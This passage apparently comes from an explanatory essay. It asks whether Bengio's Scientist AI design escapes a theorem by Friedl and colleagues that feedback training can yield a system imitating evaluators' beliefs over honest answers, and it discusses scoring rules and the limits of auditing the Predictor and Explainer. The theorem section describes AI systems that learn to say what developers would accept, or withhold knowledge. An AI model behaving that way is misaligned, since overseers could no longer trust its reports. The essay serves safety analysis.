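| Cool and rainy | yes | no sun | no sun |
| Warm, dry and windy | yes | sun | sun |
| Warm, dry and still | no | no sun | sun |

A system that answers honestly and one that predicts what the developers would accept get the same scores in training. Their answers differ only when the developers are wrong, so more examples where the developers are right would not help distinguish the two systems.

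Friedl and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose the evaluators reward answers that match their best guesses, and these guesses are always right in training but wrong in some other situation. A training method with no preference among systems that perform equally well in training may then produce one that imitates the evaluators instead of an honest one. If the evaluators make predictable mistakes during training, every sufficiently capable system will learn to imitate the evaluators, because that earns the most reward.

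The first result shows that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show how often training will fail. It also doesn't rule out methods that favour honest systems on other grounds, such as by inspecting a network's internal states.

### Does the Scientist AI escape the theorem?

Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems and name the Scientist AI as an example. One of them, Francis Rhys Ward, also co-wrote the Scientist AI paper. That paper addresses the general problem but not this theorem.

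The paper's solution is to let people ask the Predictor about x itself, not only about what someone would say about x. The Explainer must also write out the latent statements it relies on, and these affect the final probability. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is only a partial solution, because a network could have knowledge it cannot express in words. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that the design is still good enough for safety, since the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

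The Predictor outputs probabilities, whereas the theorem concerns systems that give a single answer. This difference is of limited help, because scoring rules that reward honest probabilities require someone to know whether the event happened, and nobody knows that for sunshine. One such rule penalises a forecast q by (1 − q)² if the event happens and by q² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes that the probability is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.40 for reporting 1.

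A more important difference is that the Predictor's training is meant to favor honest systems over imitators. Its objective has only one best solution, which is to assign the ideal probability to every statement, including those nobody can check. If training could measure the distance from that solution, an imitator would score worse, and the theorem would not apply.

In practice, nobody can compute the ideal probabilities, so training has to rely on the recorded data and on consistency between the Predictor's answers. This leaves the same ambiguity as in the weather example. The designers had some way to verify every statement recorded as a fact, so "x is true" and "x would pass the designers' checks" fit all of these statements equally well.

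The design is meant to resolve this by preferring short explanations. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts usually explain the data more compactly than opinions do, because one fact about a compound can account for many separate reports about it. This could work for sunshine if the data included solar panel output, which depends on the sun and not on what the developers believe. The assumption is less convincing when almost all the evidence is human opinion, or when experts share the same mistake.

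The paper presents this as an assumption to test. It suggests checking, for example, whether a statement and its translation get the same probability, and whether the Predictor treats contradictory statements consistently. These tests could expose a badly confused model, but a Predictor that had learned "careful experts would accept x" in place of "x" might pass most of them.

### What the named statements explain

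In the Montreal example, a reader can check the arithmetic and question the probability of temperatures above freezing. If the system really calculates its answer this way, the explanation is a record of the calculation rather than a justification produced afterwards, which is an advantage over a chatbot's written reasoning.

However, the Predictor can answer directly, without using the Explainer. When it does give an explanation, a neural network produces each probability in it. A reader who asks why the chance of rain is 0.21 on a day above freezing can get more statements with probabilities, but these come from the same network.

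The pavement network is much easier to inspect than the Scientist AI, because a reader can see all its tables and arrows. The Predictor has no such tables or complete graph, and Bengio and colleagues expect that its probabilities will never be perfectly consistent. The Explainer selects a few statements from an enormous number of possibilities, so a reader can't tell from the explanation whether something important was left out, and another sample might produce a different explanation.

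LawZero calls the system's reasoning "interpretable and auditable". People could audit the stated steps, but most of the computation behind each judgment would still happen inside a network that nobody understands. An auditor could check the Montreal temperature estimate against decades of weather records. But if the guardrail estimated that a new kind of answer had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, there might be no records to check that estimate against.
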